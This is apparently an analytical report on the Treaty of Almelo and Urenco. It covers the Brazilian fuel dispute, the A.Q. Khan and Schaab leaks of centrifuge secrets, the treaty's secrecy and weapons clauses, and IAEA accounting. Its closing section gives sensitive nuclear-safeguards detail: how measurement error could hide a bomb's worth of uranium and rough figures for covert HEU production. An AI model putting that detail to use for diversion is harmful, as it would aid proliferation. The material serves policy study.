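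An objecting state cannot be outvoted, but its partners can press it to give way. A blocked state can offer conditions that satisfy the objector, turn to a technology the treaty does not cover, or threaten to leave. West Germany used all three methods in the dispute over Brazil, and Britain joined it in threatening to leave. Article XV allowed governments to give notice of withdrawal from July 1981, ten years after the treaty entered into force.

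### The German agreement with Brazil

On 27 June 1975 West Germany and Brazil agreed that German industry would build eight nuclear power stations in Brazil over 15 years. The agreement also covered a uranium enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the deal's value at about 12 billion marks and argues that Bonn's reasons were mainly domestic. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government expected more than 100,000 new jobs, and the German nuclear industry needed foreign customers.

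The timing made other governments nervous. In May 1974 India had exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Brazil, like India, had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and with a reprocessing plant it could separate plutonium too.

Brazil's first choice for enrichment was the centrifuge. According to Bandarra, the Dutch and the British vetoed the export, and London also protested diplomatically to Bonn. The Wilson Center emphasizes the role of the United States, whose officials pressed the Germans to remove centrifuge technology from the early drafts. The two accounts are compatible, since a Brazilian parliamentary inquiry later heard that the United States had inspired the Dutch and British veto. Peter Hermes, who led the German negotiators, also thought it dangerous to sell machines that could make weapons-grade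 uranium. With so much opposition, the sale might well have failed even without the treaty.

Germany instead offered Brazil the jet nozzle, a method from the research centre at Karlsruhe. It mixes the uranium gas with a much lighter gas and sends it round a tight curve, where the heavier molecules drift outwards. The process used a lot of electricity and was still being tested. Hermes thought its inefficiency would make it hard to misuse. Bandarra considers this mistaken, because South Africa, which had licensed the nozzle technology in 1974, later used it in making nuclear explosives.

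Britain and the Netherlands had no vote on the nozzle because the treaty gives the committee control over exports that come out of the collaboration, and Germany had developed the nozzle alone. The treaty's ban on separate commercial enrichment applies only to the centrifuge.

### Fuel for Brazil and the Dutch conditions

Urenco was to supply Brazil with fuel until a nozzle plant was working. The fuel was for two reactors, Angra II and III, with deliveries from 1981, according to the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978). This was Urenco's first big export contract. A typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, as noted earlier, needs 109 tonnes of separative work a year, so two would have taken 218 tonnes. Urenco's total output in 1979 was about 390 tonnes, from a capacity of about 460, as Norman Lamont of the Department of Energy told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1980). The contract therefore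 required a considerable expansion at Almelo.

Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement in Vienna on 26 February 1976. According to Bannink, the Dutch government agreed in the Joint Committee in March to supply the uranium. But Bandarra writes that the Dutch initially refused to authorise the exports unless Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Perhaps the Dutch consented to the contract in principle and left the safeguards for later. In any case, they had weakened their bargaining position before securing the conditions they wanted.

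The Dutch cabinet under Joop den Uyl, a Social Democrat, was divided, and its smallest coalition party, the PPR, threatened to bring it down. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that a Labour Party congress voted against expanding Almelo by 6,511 votes to 5,114, defying the party's own ministers. A day earlier the PPR's congress had called for the Netherlands to leave Urenco in 1981.

In talks with Bonn in January 1977, the Dutch argued that Brazil could use its reprocessing plant to make a crude explosive even if it accepted full safeguards. They also had commercial worries. They feared that the Brazilian deal could delay the Almelo expansion, for which they were already struggling to find private investors, and that the United States might retaliate. They proposed to delay the export permit until the plant was ready, and Brazil protested.

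Britain was easier to satisfy. Once Brazil had accepted IAEA safeguards, London largely agreed with Bonn that a supplier could export nuclear technology if the buyer accepted adequate inspections. But the British shared the Dutch concern about plutonium and wanted it kept in a controlled store. Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA's statute allows for such a scheme, but nobody had set one up. Brazil refused any arrangement that would put a store on its soil partly outside Brazilian law.

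By late 1977 Schmidt was pressing the Dutch to accept a compromise from July. He argued that Brazil's commitment ran out on 31 March 1978 and that it might then turn to the United States or France. According to Bannink, West Germany and Britain threatened to end their participation in the treaty in 1981, and West Germany warned that without a quick decision on Almelo it would have to build an enrichment plant at home.

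In December the Dutch government gave way. Brazil would store its plutonium under IAEA rules if such rules existed by 1985, when the first Urenco fuel would be due for reprocessing. If not, the three partners and Brazil would work out a scheme of their own. Brazil accepted this in January 1978, as the British minister Frank Judd later confirmed in Hansard.

The Dutch parliament would not accept these terms. Around the end of January it approved the expansion of Almelo but demanded a firmer agreement on plutonium storage by 1981. It also wanted every new Urenco customer to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in a country, not just what it imports.

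The CIA thought the Dutch had little leverage, because it expected Britain and West Germany to supply Brazil without them if they kept resisting, even if that destroyed the consortium. It also reported that some German businessmen were disappointed when the Dutch approved the expansion, because they had hoped for an excuse to push the Dutch out of Urenco and build at Gronau. The agency said a refusal would have exposed the Dutch to enormous claims for damages, but it didn't name the legal basis. If the other governments had brought such a claim under the treaty, the Dutch could have tried to block arbitration by objecting on security grounds. A claim by a company under a commercial contract would have been harder to block.

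In March between 45,000 and 50,000 people demonstrated in Almelo against the expansion. That month the Labour MP Leo Abse asked in the House of Commons whether Britain would use its own veto. Hansard (1978) records the reply of the Energy Secretary, Tony Benn, "There is no need for a veto", which he gave because he considered the conditions adequate. Schmidt's deadline of 31 March passed, but Brazil had still not gone elsewhere by 11 May, when the Foreign Office minister Evan Luard told MPs that discussions with the Dutch, the Germans and Brazil were continuing, according to Hansard (1978).

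The Dutch partner in Urenco began the groundwork at Almelo on 16 May, before the argument had ended, with an advance of 2.5 million guilders from the state. At the end of June the Dutch parliament approved the supply to Brazil. The parties in favour held 81 of the 150 seats. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, several critics among the Christian Democrats went along because the cabinet might otherwise have fallen.

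### The terms of September 1978

The Dutch and Brazilian governments exchanged notes in Brasilia on 1 September 1978. The Dutch treaty series published them in Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1978). Britain and West Germany exchanged similar notes with Brazil. Under the Dutch ones:

- The safeguards agreement of February 1976, including its ban on explosive use, applies to the uranium and to any nuclear material that Brazil makes from it.
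- Brazil needs West Germany's consent before it exports any of this material, and has to send the Dutch government copies of its reports to the IAEA.
- Brazil and West Germany agree on how to protect the material physically.
- All four governments promote an IAEA scheme for storing plutonium. If none is in place when Urenco's fuel is ready for reprocessing in Brazil, they agree on a temporary scheme based on the same principles and invite the IAEA to take part.

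Bandarra describes the plutonium store as under West German supervision, with British and Dutch access on request. The published notes contain no such arrangement and leave all four governments to work out the details of a temporary scheme.

The Dutch ambassador added a statement of how his government understood the notes. If no IAEA scheme existed two years before reprocessing was due, the four governments would start work on a scheme of their own, and one of the two schemes would be ready in time. Reprocessing was due in 1985, so this work would start in 1983. The Dutch parliament had asked for an agreement by 1981.

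Under a second exchange of notes in Bonn three days later, also in Tractatenblad, West Germany has to get Dutch agreement before it allows Brazil to re-export uranium that came from the Netherlands or material made from it. West Germany also has to tell the Dutch what physical protection it has agreed with Brazil and seek their agreement to any changes.

This right depended on where Urenco enriched the uranium. In April 1981 it emerged that Capenhurst, not Almelo, would do the work from early 1982. The Dutch government's say over re-exports applied only to material from the Netherlands, so it did not cover uranium from Capenhurst. Britain also became responsible for the export licence. Only the plutonium clause still gave the Dutch a role, because it covered all fuel that Urenco enriched. The change of plant thus removed much of what the Dutch had negotiated, though nothing in the sources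 suggests that Urenco moved the work for that reason.

The contract shrank as Brazil ran short of money and its programme fell behind. Germany eventually supplied one reactor, Angra II, but neither the enrichment plant nor the reprocessing plant. The plutonium scheme that had caused most of the trouble apparently never had to operate. Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, and Bannink still lists it as a Urenco customer in 2020. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Exchange of Letters between the Government of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1978) records no termination of the Dutch–Brazilian notes. DW reported on the 1975 agreement's fiftieth anniversary that it was also still in force, although Germany had closed its own reactors.

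### Did the veto help?

The unanimity rule mattered for the fuel contract but not for the sale of centrifuges, which was the more dangerous export. Under majority voting, West Germany would still have lost the vote on centrifuges, because Britain and the Netherlands both opposed the sale. On the fuel contract, Britain and West Germany would have outvoted the Dutch.

According to the CIA, the Dutch pushed throughout for tighter safeguards, above all on plutonium. Without this pressure, Brazil would probably have received its fuel on the terms of the 1976 safeguards agreement. Most of what the Dutch gained came before parliament intervened. The plutonium terms that Brazil accepted in January 1978 are almost the same as those in the September notes. Eight more months of dispute added the two-year warning in the ambassador's statement and perhaps gave the Dutch a say over re-exports.

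A more basic argument for unanimity does not depend on the Brazilian terms. Each government was sharing its own secrets with the other two. If two partners could have exported those secrets over the third's objection, a cautious government would have had good reason to stay out. The partnership probably could not have formed without some veto, at least over exports of the technology. The argument is weaker for exports of reactor fuel, because a buyer cannot learn from the fuel how to build a centrifuge.

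However, two and a half years passed between the Dutch consent in the committee and the final notes, and British and German officials complained that customers were losing confidence in Urenco as a supplier.

The more serious objection is that a veto can push the business somewhere the objector has no influence. Brazil did not get the centrifuge, but it got a contract for the nozzle enrichment process, over which the Dutch and the British had no say. The process never became commercially viable in Brazil, more because of its engineering than because of the committee. The partners also could not stop Brazil from working by itself. It became officially known in 1989 that Brazil had run a separate military nuclear programme alongside its civilian one with Germany.

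Germany's threat to build at home ended in December 1978, when the Dutch government agreed to a plant at Gronau inside the treaty, under the same committee and safeguards. The Brazilian dispute was probably not the only reason for Gronau, since German businessmen already wanted it. But the agreement shows how the partners could reduce the pressure to leave by giving an impatient state more of what it wanted within the partnership.

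The power of a veto depends on what the other partners can do without the state that uses it. By 1978 Britain had a plant at Capenhurst and West Germany was ready to build one. Deliveries to Brazil were to begin in 1981, the first year either country could give notice to leave. The Dutch government knew this and told parliament that it had to satisfy its partners to keep some influence over their exports. A state in that position can use its veto to get better terms, but it may lose the veto altogether if it insists on refusing.

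### What parliaments can find out

The committee meets in secret. It dealt with a proposal to supply American reactors that make tritium for nuclear weapons. The Laka Foundation, the Dutch documentation centre where Bannink works, then went to court to obtain the committee's papers. The Amsterdam court ruled that the treaty's secrecy rules take precedence over national law. Bannink concludes that the Dutch papers on the supervision of Urenco since 1970 will stay secret forever. The three governments could presumably still agree to release them, but no outsider can force them to.

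Parliaments mostly learn of the results afterwards. In July 1978 Benn told MPs they would get the documents on Brazil only once the governments had formally exchanged them (Hansard, 1978). In December, three months after the Dutch notes had taken effect, he reported that the documents were in the Commons library (Hansard, 1978). The Dutch constitution did not require parliamentary approval for the notes. They entered into force on the day of the exchange, and the treaty series printed them in November.

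The Dutch parliament has had some means of steering policy in the committee, despite Bannink's stronger claim that it has none. In 1971 the Labour Party and D66, a liberal party, supported the treaty only after the foreign minister, Joseph Luns, made several commitments, including that enriched uranium would go to France only for non-military use. In 1978 parliament was able to hold up the Brazilian contract for months because the cabinet needed its support for the supply and for the expansion at Almelo. MPs can constrain a minister before a vote in the committee if the minister needs something from them. They have much less chance when Urenco needs no new plant or public money, because then they may not know that a vote is coming.

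The fullest accounts of the bargaining over Brazil come from outside the committee. Bandarra worked largely from German and Brazilian archives, and the CIA did not release its February 1978 report until September 2020.

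## Keeping centrifuge secrets in three countries

In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, got access to a German centrifuge design. He returned to Pakistan, which used what he had learned to build an enrichment programme. Annex II of the Treaty of Almelo contains the partners' rules for preventing such leaks. Dutch officials and managers broke several of them, and Britain and West Germany received no official account of the breach until 1979.

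### What Annex II requires

The secrecy rules took effect before the rest of the treaty. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists an *Interim Agreement on security procedures and classification* (1970), which came into force on the day of the signing at Almelo. The treaty's Annex II replaced it the following year. The annex, as published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, covers secrets that one state passes to another and secrets that the joint work produces.

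For a document that one state hands over, the state of origin decides how secret it is. For the results of joint work, the Joint Committee gives directions under a common classification policy. The annex also matches the three countries' grades:

| United Kingdom | West Germany | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Streng Geheim | Zeer Geheim |
| Secret | Geheim | Geheim |
| Confidential | VS-Vertraulich | Confidentieel or Vertrouwelijk |
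| Restricted | VS-Nur für den Dienstgebrauch | Dienstgeheim |

The receiving state adds its own stamp and may not lower or remove the classification grade without the consent of the state of origin. West Germany could therefore stop the Dutch from declassifying a German drawing, but under the annex it had no say over which Dutch employees read the drawing.

Each state protects shared material as it protects its own secrets of the same grade. It must also meet minimum standards that the three governments have agreed on, which the annex does not list. Norman Lamont of the Department of Energy revealed one of these rules in a House of Commons debate on the Khan case in December 1979. He said it had been clear from the beginning that citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only if the Joint Committee expressly agreed (Hansard, 1979).

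Each state names one agency to carry out the rules on its territory. The committee can call for reports from any of the three agencies at any time. But all its decisions must be unanimous, so a government could presumably block a request to its own agency.

Secret papers travel between the countries by diplomatic bag or by another secure means the agencies agree on. A British engineer who wants to see a restricted part of the Almelo site must have British clearance for the right grade. The British agency must also accredit him in writing to the Dutch agency, specifying how long the accreditation lasts, what it covers and the highest grade he may see. The Dutch agency must know about each visit beforehand and notify the people who control access to the site. These provisions deal with visitors and do not mention a host country's own contractors.

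If a state loses material that it received from a partner, or has "reasonable suspicion" that somebody has disclosed it, it must inform the agency in the state of origin "without delay". If the material came out of the joint work, it must inform the Joint Committee instead.

Under paragraph 9(b), only the state where the breach happened may investigate whether it was a crime and prosecute it. The other governments can submit information that might help start a case. The government of the state of origin or the committee later learns whether a prosecution took place and how it ended. The partners have no right to question witnesses, see the evidence or insist on a trial. This follows from the decision to leave each plant under ordinary national law, and no government was likely to accept foreign detectives on its territory. But it leaves the investigation to the government most likely to be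 embarrassed by the findings.

### How Khan reached the German papers

Khan had come to Europe to study metallurgy. In 1972 he took a job at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm in the Stork group that worked for Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco.

It is unclear what Khan was cleared to read. *Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British government file on the affair, contains two versions. In one, his clearance for Urenco work stopped at "restricted", the lowest of the four grades, and FDO gave him secret papers through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch had cleared him up to "secret", and a security officer later had to retire for not informing the Joint Committee. Lamont confirmed that nobody had asked the committee to approve Khan. The vetting rule for outsiders would have given Britain and West Germany a veto over his access, but only if someone in the Netherlands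 had applied it.

Need-to-know restrictions also failed. Khan was a metallurgist, yet he spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that Almelo was going to produce. He also spent several days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box", and staff saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. At the time, he denied passing these documents to Pakistan.

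The partnership helped create this opening. The three countries were pooling their designs, so the Dutch had a German secret to translate. Using a subcontractor added another employer between the secret and the governments that were supposed to protect it.

Better vetting might not have stopped Khan. According to *Part 1*, the Dutch had no grounds before 1975 to think that he was collecting information for Pakistan, and officials may not have regarded Pakistan as a proliferation risk. The usual clearance procedure was meant to protect state secrets and did not test whether somebody might help another country get the bomb. *Part 1* also suggests that India's nuclear explosion in May 1974 may have changed Khan's mind. If so, a check in 1972 would have found nothing, and only regular reviews of people who already had access could have caught the change.

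### The warnings and Khan's departure

Dutch managers had reason to worry before Khan left. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that somebody at Almelo caught him reading secret documents he had not been asked to translate. The plant's officials had him moved back to Amsterdam, to a department unconnected with Almelo. The BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, began an inquiry and heard from neighbours that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often visited his house. Khan left before the inquiry got much further.

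Khan left for Pakistan around the end of 1975. The Dutch radio programme Argos, in a report reproduced by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), says he was employed from May 1972 to March 1976. Both dates can be right if FDO kept him on its books for a few months after he left. A lawyer who had represented the firm later recalled that Khan went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, tried to raise the alarm. Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry, gives the fullest official chronology. In mid-1975, by Veerman's account, Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's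 name. During a car journey in 1976, he told his supervisor that he was surprised by the colleague's access, but kept it vague because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.

On 9 September 1976, when it was clear that Khan would not return, Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's management, with a BVD official present. He told them about the drawings and said that he had more than once been offered a free ticket to Pakistan.

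People still dispute whether Veerman gave a usable warning in time. He told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the Dutch government's inquiry dated his warning to September 1976. Two anonymous calls to a secretary may not have been enough for anyone to act on. However, the Dutch duty to inform their partners did not depend on Veerman's account. Khan's managers had already taken him off centrifuge work in 1975, and from September 1976 the security service had a detailed accusation from a named witness. It is hard to call that less than reasonable suspicion, which the Dutch should have reported at once under paragraph 9(a).

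Khan kept writing to former colleagues and contractors for more information. He also visited the Netherlands and the factory of a firm that supplied Pakistan with steel tubes. In mid-1977 he wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of classified items, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to a 1979 BVD report, Veerman said that someone at FDO had thought the letter would endanger the company if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. If his account is right, FDO, a subcontractor, kept evidence from the authorities to protect itself.

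### What happened to Veerman

FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman in October 1977, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job the following July. He believed the government had arranged the dismissal with the company. In 1986 the National Ombudsman found that the dismissal was not directly connected to the information he had given the BVD. In July 2020 the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. Both findings can be right, because the Ombudsman examined the security service's conduct while the Huis examined the employer.

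Veerman also said that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, searched his home and pressed him to keep quiet. The Ministerie van BZK found records of only three conversations with the BVD and no evidence of intimidation or an unlawful search. It concluded that the state owed him no compensation. However, it called his conduct praiseworthy and regretted that recognition had taken so long. Veerman had died in February 2021, about nine months before the memo.

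The ministry was assessing a service for which its own minister was responsible, and many of the papers no longer existed. Veerman's accounts also varied over the years, according to Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book on him. Van Delft doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan simply by taking Veerman seriously, but he thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) had called for an independent inquiry by the supervisor of the intelligence services, because that body can see all their files.

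### The Dutch inquiry

By April 1979 the press was reporting allegations about Khan, and Britain asked for a full report to the Joint Committee. On 16 June the Dutch representative told the committee that his government had set up an internal investigation, and shared some interim findings. The British and Germans asked for a thorough inquiry but could not take part in it. Britain received the full report in confidence in October.

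The Labour MP Tam Dalyell spent the autumn asking why the partners had heard nothing for four years. In December Lamont told him that the British government had asked the Dutch the same thing and had "received no satisfactory explanation". Dalyell proposed a joint British and German inquiry, but the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, refused. The inquiry could have examined what the two governments had lost, but would have had no power over Dutch witnesses or papers. In January 1980, Thatcher said that the Dutch report looked at how far Dutch officials had understood the significance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980). She could not discuss its findings because the Dutch had not decided whether to publish them.

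The Dutch parliament received a version on 29 February. Hansard (1980) records that the Dutch government deeply regretted the affair and promised to do its utmost to prevent another. According to inlichtingendiensten.nl, parliament's intelligence committee had already discussed the BVD's part in the affair with the minister in October, in the BVD's building.

According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the report to parliament left out the investigators' July 1979 finding that Khan had obtained parts of a very advanced Dutch centrifuge design. The ministries did not release the original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), until 22 December 2005. In a debate the next month, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, then Minister of Economic Affairs, defended the delay by saying that the report named suppliers and important components, which together made "a kind of shopping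 list", according to the Tweede Kamer record. That was a good reason to remove the names, but a weaker one for letting parliament believe for 25 years that Khan had seen only older technology.

### A conviction and its reversal

In February 1981 the Dutch authorities announced a criminal investigation of Khan. They issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have extradited him. They also investigated FDO and Van Doorne's Transmissie, a company in Tilburg. On 14 November 1983 the Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison.

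An appeal court overturned Khan's conviction because the summons had gone to the wrong address. The Dutch state could have tried him again but decided against it. The government reasoned that a new trial would probably have ended in another conviction in absentia, according to a 2006 summary by the Christian Democrat MP De Pater-van der Meer. This was a reasonable view of Khan's own case, though a valid judgment would at least have established what he had done. Under paragraph 9(b), Germany could not bring the case instead, even though the design was German.

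The court's file later went missing. Dawn's *Dutch court loses Dr Qadeer* reports that the judge who had sentenced Khan learned this after asking to see the file, and came to suspect that somebody had lost it deliberately. An official inquiry, Rijksarchiefinspectie's *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), concluded that the archive had probably destroyed the file under its normal rules, but could not rule out that a borrower had never returned it. Only the record of the hearing and the judgment survive.

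Ruud Lubbers, Minister of Economic Affairs in 1975 and Prime Minister from 1982 to 1994, gave another explanation for the failure to hold Khan. In August 2005, he said that the Dutch had refrained from detaining Khan in 1975 and 1986 because the CIA wanted to learn more about his activities, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report* (2005) records that the US State Department declined to comment on events "long in the past".

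Lubbers held senior office at both times, but he was speaking from memory up to 30 years later, and no document has confirmed his claim. MPs in the 2006 debate did not agree on what he had said. One of them, Blom, understood from the press that Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and had therefore assumed there was no need to prosecute. The Justice Minister, Piet Hein Donner, had told parliament that he knew of no source for American interference. His critics replied that he could hardly be sure with the criminal file missing, although a secret request from a foreign intelligence service might never have been in it.

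If Lubbers was right, the Dutch behaved worse towards their treaty partners, because they would have discussed Khan with the United States without telling Britain or West Germany. Annex II has no exception for intelligence operations.

### What Pakistan and its customers gained

Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than two and a half years after Khan left the Netherlands. It used machines adapted from the German design he had worked with, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). Union Carbide had thought a country with little industry would take about eight years to make HEU. Pakistan had not yet made any, but it had saved itself much of the development work.

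In the 2006 debate, Brinkhorst told MPs that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge of what they made. The GreenLeft MP Farah Karimi objected that international inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that were said to match Dutch ones. Khan may not have needed to steal a complete set, since he had studied the papers at work and at home and could take notes.

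The list of suppliers was valuable in itself. According to Time, Pakistani officials used it as a shopping list, buying the items one by one through agents and dummy companies in Europe. The British file says Pakistan obtained 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) puts the number exported from the Netherlands at 6,500. Pakistan also bought inverters, electrical equipment that a centrifuge plant needs.

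Dalyell argued that British officials would have been quicker to ask why Pakistan wanted special inverters if they had been told about Khan earlier. A dummy company in Swansea had allegedly bought some from a factory in Swindon. Britain did not require a licence to export them until 9 November 1978, seven months after Pakistan first enriched uranium.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In early February 2004 Khan confessed that he had sold nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*. *The A.Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) describes him as the starting point of a global network. Argos reported that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya were based on the advanced Dutch design that parliament had not heard about in 1980. Libya had agreed in December 2003 to give up its programme, before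 it had a working enrichment plant. Iran went much further and built large plants with machines derived from those Khan supplied. How much he helped North Korea is less certain, but by 2010 it could show American visitors its own centrifuge plant.

The Dutch courts were lenient with Khan's helpers. Prosecutors took one company and one person among Urenco's Dutch suppliers to court, and one of the cases ended in an acquittal in 1984. In December 2005 Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman and friend of Khan, stood trial for an economic offence. Karimi told MPs that the court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him €100,000. She complained that he had been able to supply Khan's network for 30 years.

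### Closer monitoring and a second leak

The partners did not rewrite Annex II after the Khan affair. Urenco reviewed its security at the committee's request, and on 19 September 1979 the committee concluded that the existing rules were adequate in principle. It asked security experts from the three governments to study detailed improvements. It also agreed to monitor the rules more closely and to receive regular reports from the national security authorities.

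The regular reports were the most useful change. Until then the annex had only allowed the committee to ask for reports, which, as the Khan case shows, helps little if nobody knows there is something to ask about. But the national authorities still wrote the reports, so an authority that had overlooked a breach, or wanted to hide one, would also write the report on it. Lamont continued to describe the application of the rules as essentially a matter for each government.

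A second leak occurred in Germany about ten years later. In the late 1980s Iraq recruited several German centrifuge specialists who had worked for MAN, a Munich engineering company that developed machines for the German side of Urenco. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, sold the Iraqis classified design documents and centrifuge parts around 1990. Iraq had tested a prototype by the time of the 1991 Gulf War, which ended the programme before Iraq could build a working plant. A German court convicted Schaab of treason in 1999.

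The rule on citizens of a fourth country would not have helped here, because Schaab was German and had a legitimate reason to know the secrets when he learned them. The weakness was again at the contractor, this time in its control over papers and people after a job had ended. Annex II covers how to move a document from one state to another and how to admit a visitor. It has no specific provision for an engineer who still has drawings after leaving a supplier and is looking for work.

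Germany alone was responsible for prosecuting the case, as the Netherlands was for Khan's, and it obtained a conviction. Paragraph 9(b) therefore does not always prevent a successful prosecution. Much depends on whether the suspect is within reach of the courts and how far the government is willing to pursue him.

### Would a national programme have kept the secret?

Brinkhorst told those who blamed the Netherlands that Khan had also gathered knowledge and goods in other countries, including Britain and the United States. National programmes can leak too. Klaus Fuchs, whom Dalyell mentioned in the 1979 debate, passed secrets to the Soviet Union from inside Britain's own atomic programme after the war. Schaab learned his trade at a German company, so a purely German project might have lost him in the same way.

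Still, a purely Dutch programme could not have given Khan a German design to translate. Because the partners pooled their machines, each country could leak the others' secrets. More offices held the same papers, and the safety of each design came to depend on the least careful of the three governments. Sharing also helped once the breach became known, because Britain and West Germany had a treaty right to hear about it and used the committee to demand a report and a security review. Without partners, the Dutch government would have had to answer only to its own parliament, which received the edited version of the report.

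The Dutch government classified centrifuge technology in March 1961, at American request, because of the proliferation threat. It had therefore known about the risks for more than ten years when Khan's employers were handling the technology. Brinkhorst was wrong to tell MPs, as part of his defence, that the technology had not been secret until the early 1970s and that nobody had seen it as a proliferation threat before then.

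Brinkhorst listed five improvements since 1979. He said that Urenco's own security had become much stronger, but most of the other changes concerned goods and how countries control them. Supplier countries share lists of sensitive items and information about suspicious buyers. A European regulation has covered goods with both civilian and military uses since 1994, and the authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item if they suspect misuse. These controls would have made Khan's purchases much harder. They would have done less about the 16 days he spent with the German papers, and Brinkhorst said that knowledge in people's heads is much harder to control. When Urenco's technology later went to new host states, the partners used black-box supply, delivering working machines without the knowledge to build them, so that staff there would have much less to leak.

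## Verifying peaceful use and drawing the line at military use

The secrecy rules keep outsiders away from Urenco's centrifuges, but inspectors have to find out what the machines produce. Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo sets out the partners' promises about nuclear weapons, and Article VII requires inspections to check that they keep them. The promises cover nuclear explosives but not every military use. This gap became important in June 2026, when it emerged that the British government had asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel for defence.

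### What Article VI forbids

The two paragraphs of Article VI bind different actors. In paragraph 1, the three states promise that nothing from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear explosives. This rules out a German or Dutch bomb but not a British one, because Britain was already a nuclear-weapon state, having exploded its first bomb in 1952.

Paragraph 2 does apply to Britain, but it covers only what the joint enterprises produce. The governments must ensure that these companies do not produce "weapons grade uranium for the manufacture of nuclear weapons" or other explosives. A company breaches this limit only if the uranium is both weapons grade and made for explosives. The limit therefore does not cover uranium enriched to 90% for a submarine reactor, or ordinary reactor fuel that ends up serving a weapons programme. The treaty does not define "weapons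 grade", so a company that made 60% uranium for a bomb could at least argue that it had complied.

| Case | Article VI(1) | Article VI(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany uses shared technology to build a bomb | Forbids it | Also forbids it if a Urenco company makes the uranium |
| Urenco makes 90% uranium for British warheads | Does not apply | Forbids it |
| Urenco makes 90% uranium for British submarines | Does not apply | Does not forbid it |
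| A British state plant outside Urenco makes 90% uranium for warheads | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In the fourth case, no article of the treaty expressly stops Britain from using centrifuges for its own weapons if it does so in its own plant, even though the governments presented the treaty as peaceful.

The preamble has the same limit. It refers to enriched uranium "for purposes other than the manufacture of nuclear weapons", a wider category than peaceful purposes because it includes submarine fuel. The negotiators could easily have written "peaceful purposes", a standard phrase in nuclear agreements, and Britain already had nuclear submarines in 1970.

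Article VII calls for "appropriate safeguards procedures" to verify the promises in Article VI. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that there is no bomb programme, but the treaty does not also require them to confirm that all use is civilian.

### Inspecting a plant whose machines are secret

The IAEA verifies the use of nuclear material at all four Urenco sites, according to the German government's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026), a reply to questions from the Left Party. Euratom also inspects the German and Dutch plants. The national nuclear regulators do the equivalent work in Britain and the United States.

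Euratom inspects a plant to check that companies use their material for the purpose they have declared, and a company that breaks the rules faces European sanctions. The IAEA inspects the same plant to check on the states. Under an agreement that took effect in 1977, it uses Euratom's findings but has to reach its own conclusion about whether Germany or the Netherlands has diverted any material. In practice, the two inspectorates share instruments and much of the work.

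Their starting point is accounting. Operators weigh every cylinder of uranium that enters or leaves, measure its enrichment and take stock at least once a year. If $I_0$ and $I_1$ are the opening and closing stocks, $R$ is what the plant received and $S$ what it shipped, the material unaccounted for is

$$\text{MUF} = I_0 + R - S - I_1$$

With perfect measurements and no theft, the result would be zero. Real measurements have errors, and at a large plant these add up. If Almelo used its whole capacity to make 3.3% fuel, it would take in about 9,300 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing some 66 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.2% at enrichment plants, or roughly 130 kilograms in this case. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, so enough material for a bomb could be missing even if the discrepancy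 were within the expected measurement error.

Accounting is even worse at catching secret production of HEU. One bomb's worth needs only about 6 tonnes of natural feed, less than a thousandth of what Almelo would use in a year, and an operator could also bring in unrecorded uranium. Few machines are needed. Once the operator had rearranged the cascades, one per cent of Almelo's capacity could produce a significant quantity from natural uranium in about 38 days, and faster from reactor fuel.

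Inspectors can look for such changes in the cascade halls, the rooms where the centrifuges stand. Extra pipes between cascades or an unexplained point for drawing off gas would be a warning sign. But a visitor could also learn the most about the technology there, and IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so owners of centrifuge plants wanted inspectors to stay outside the halls and watch what went in and out.

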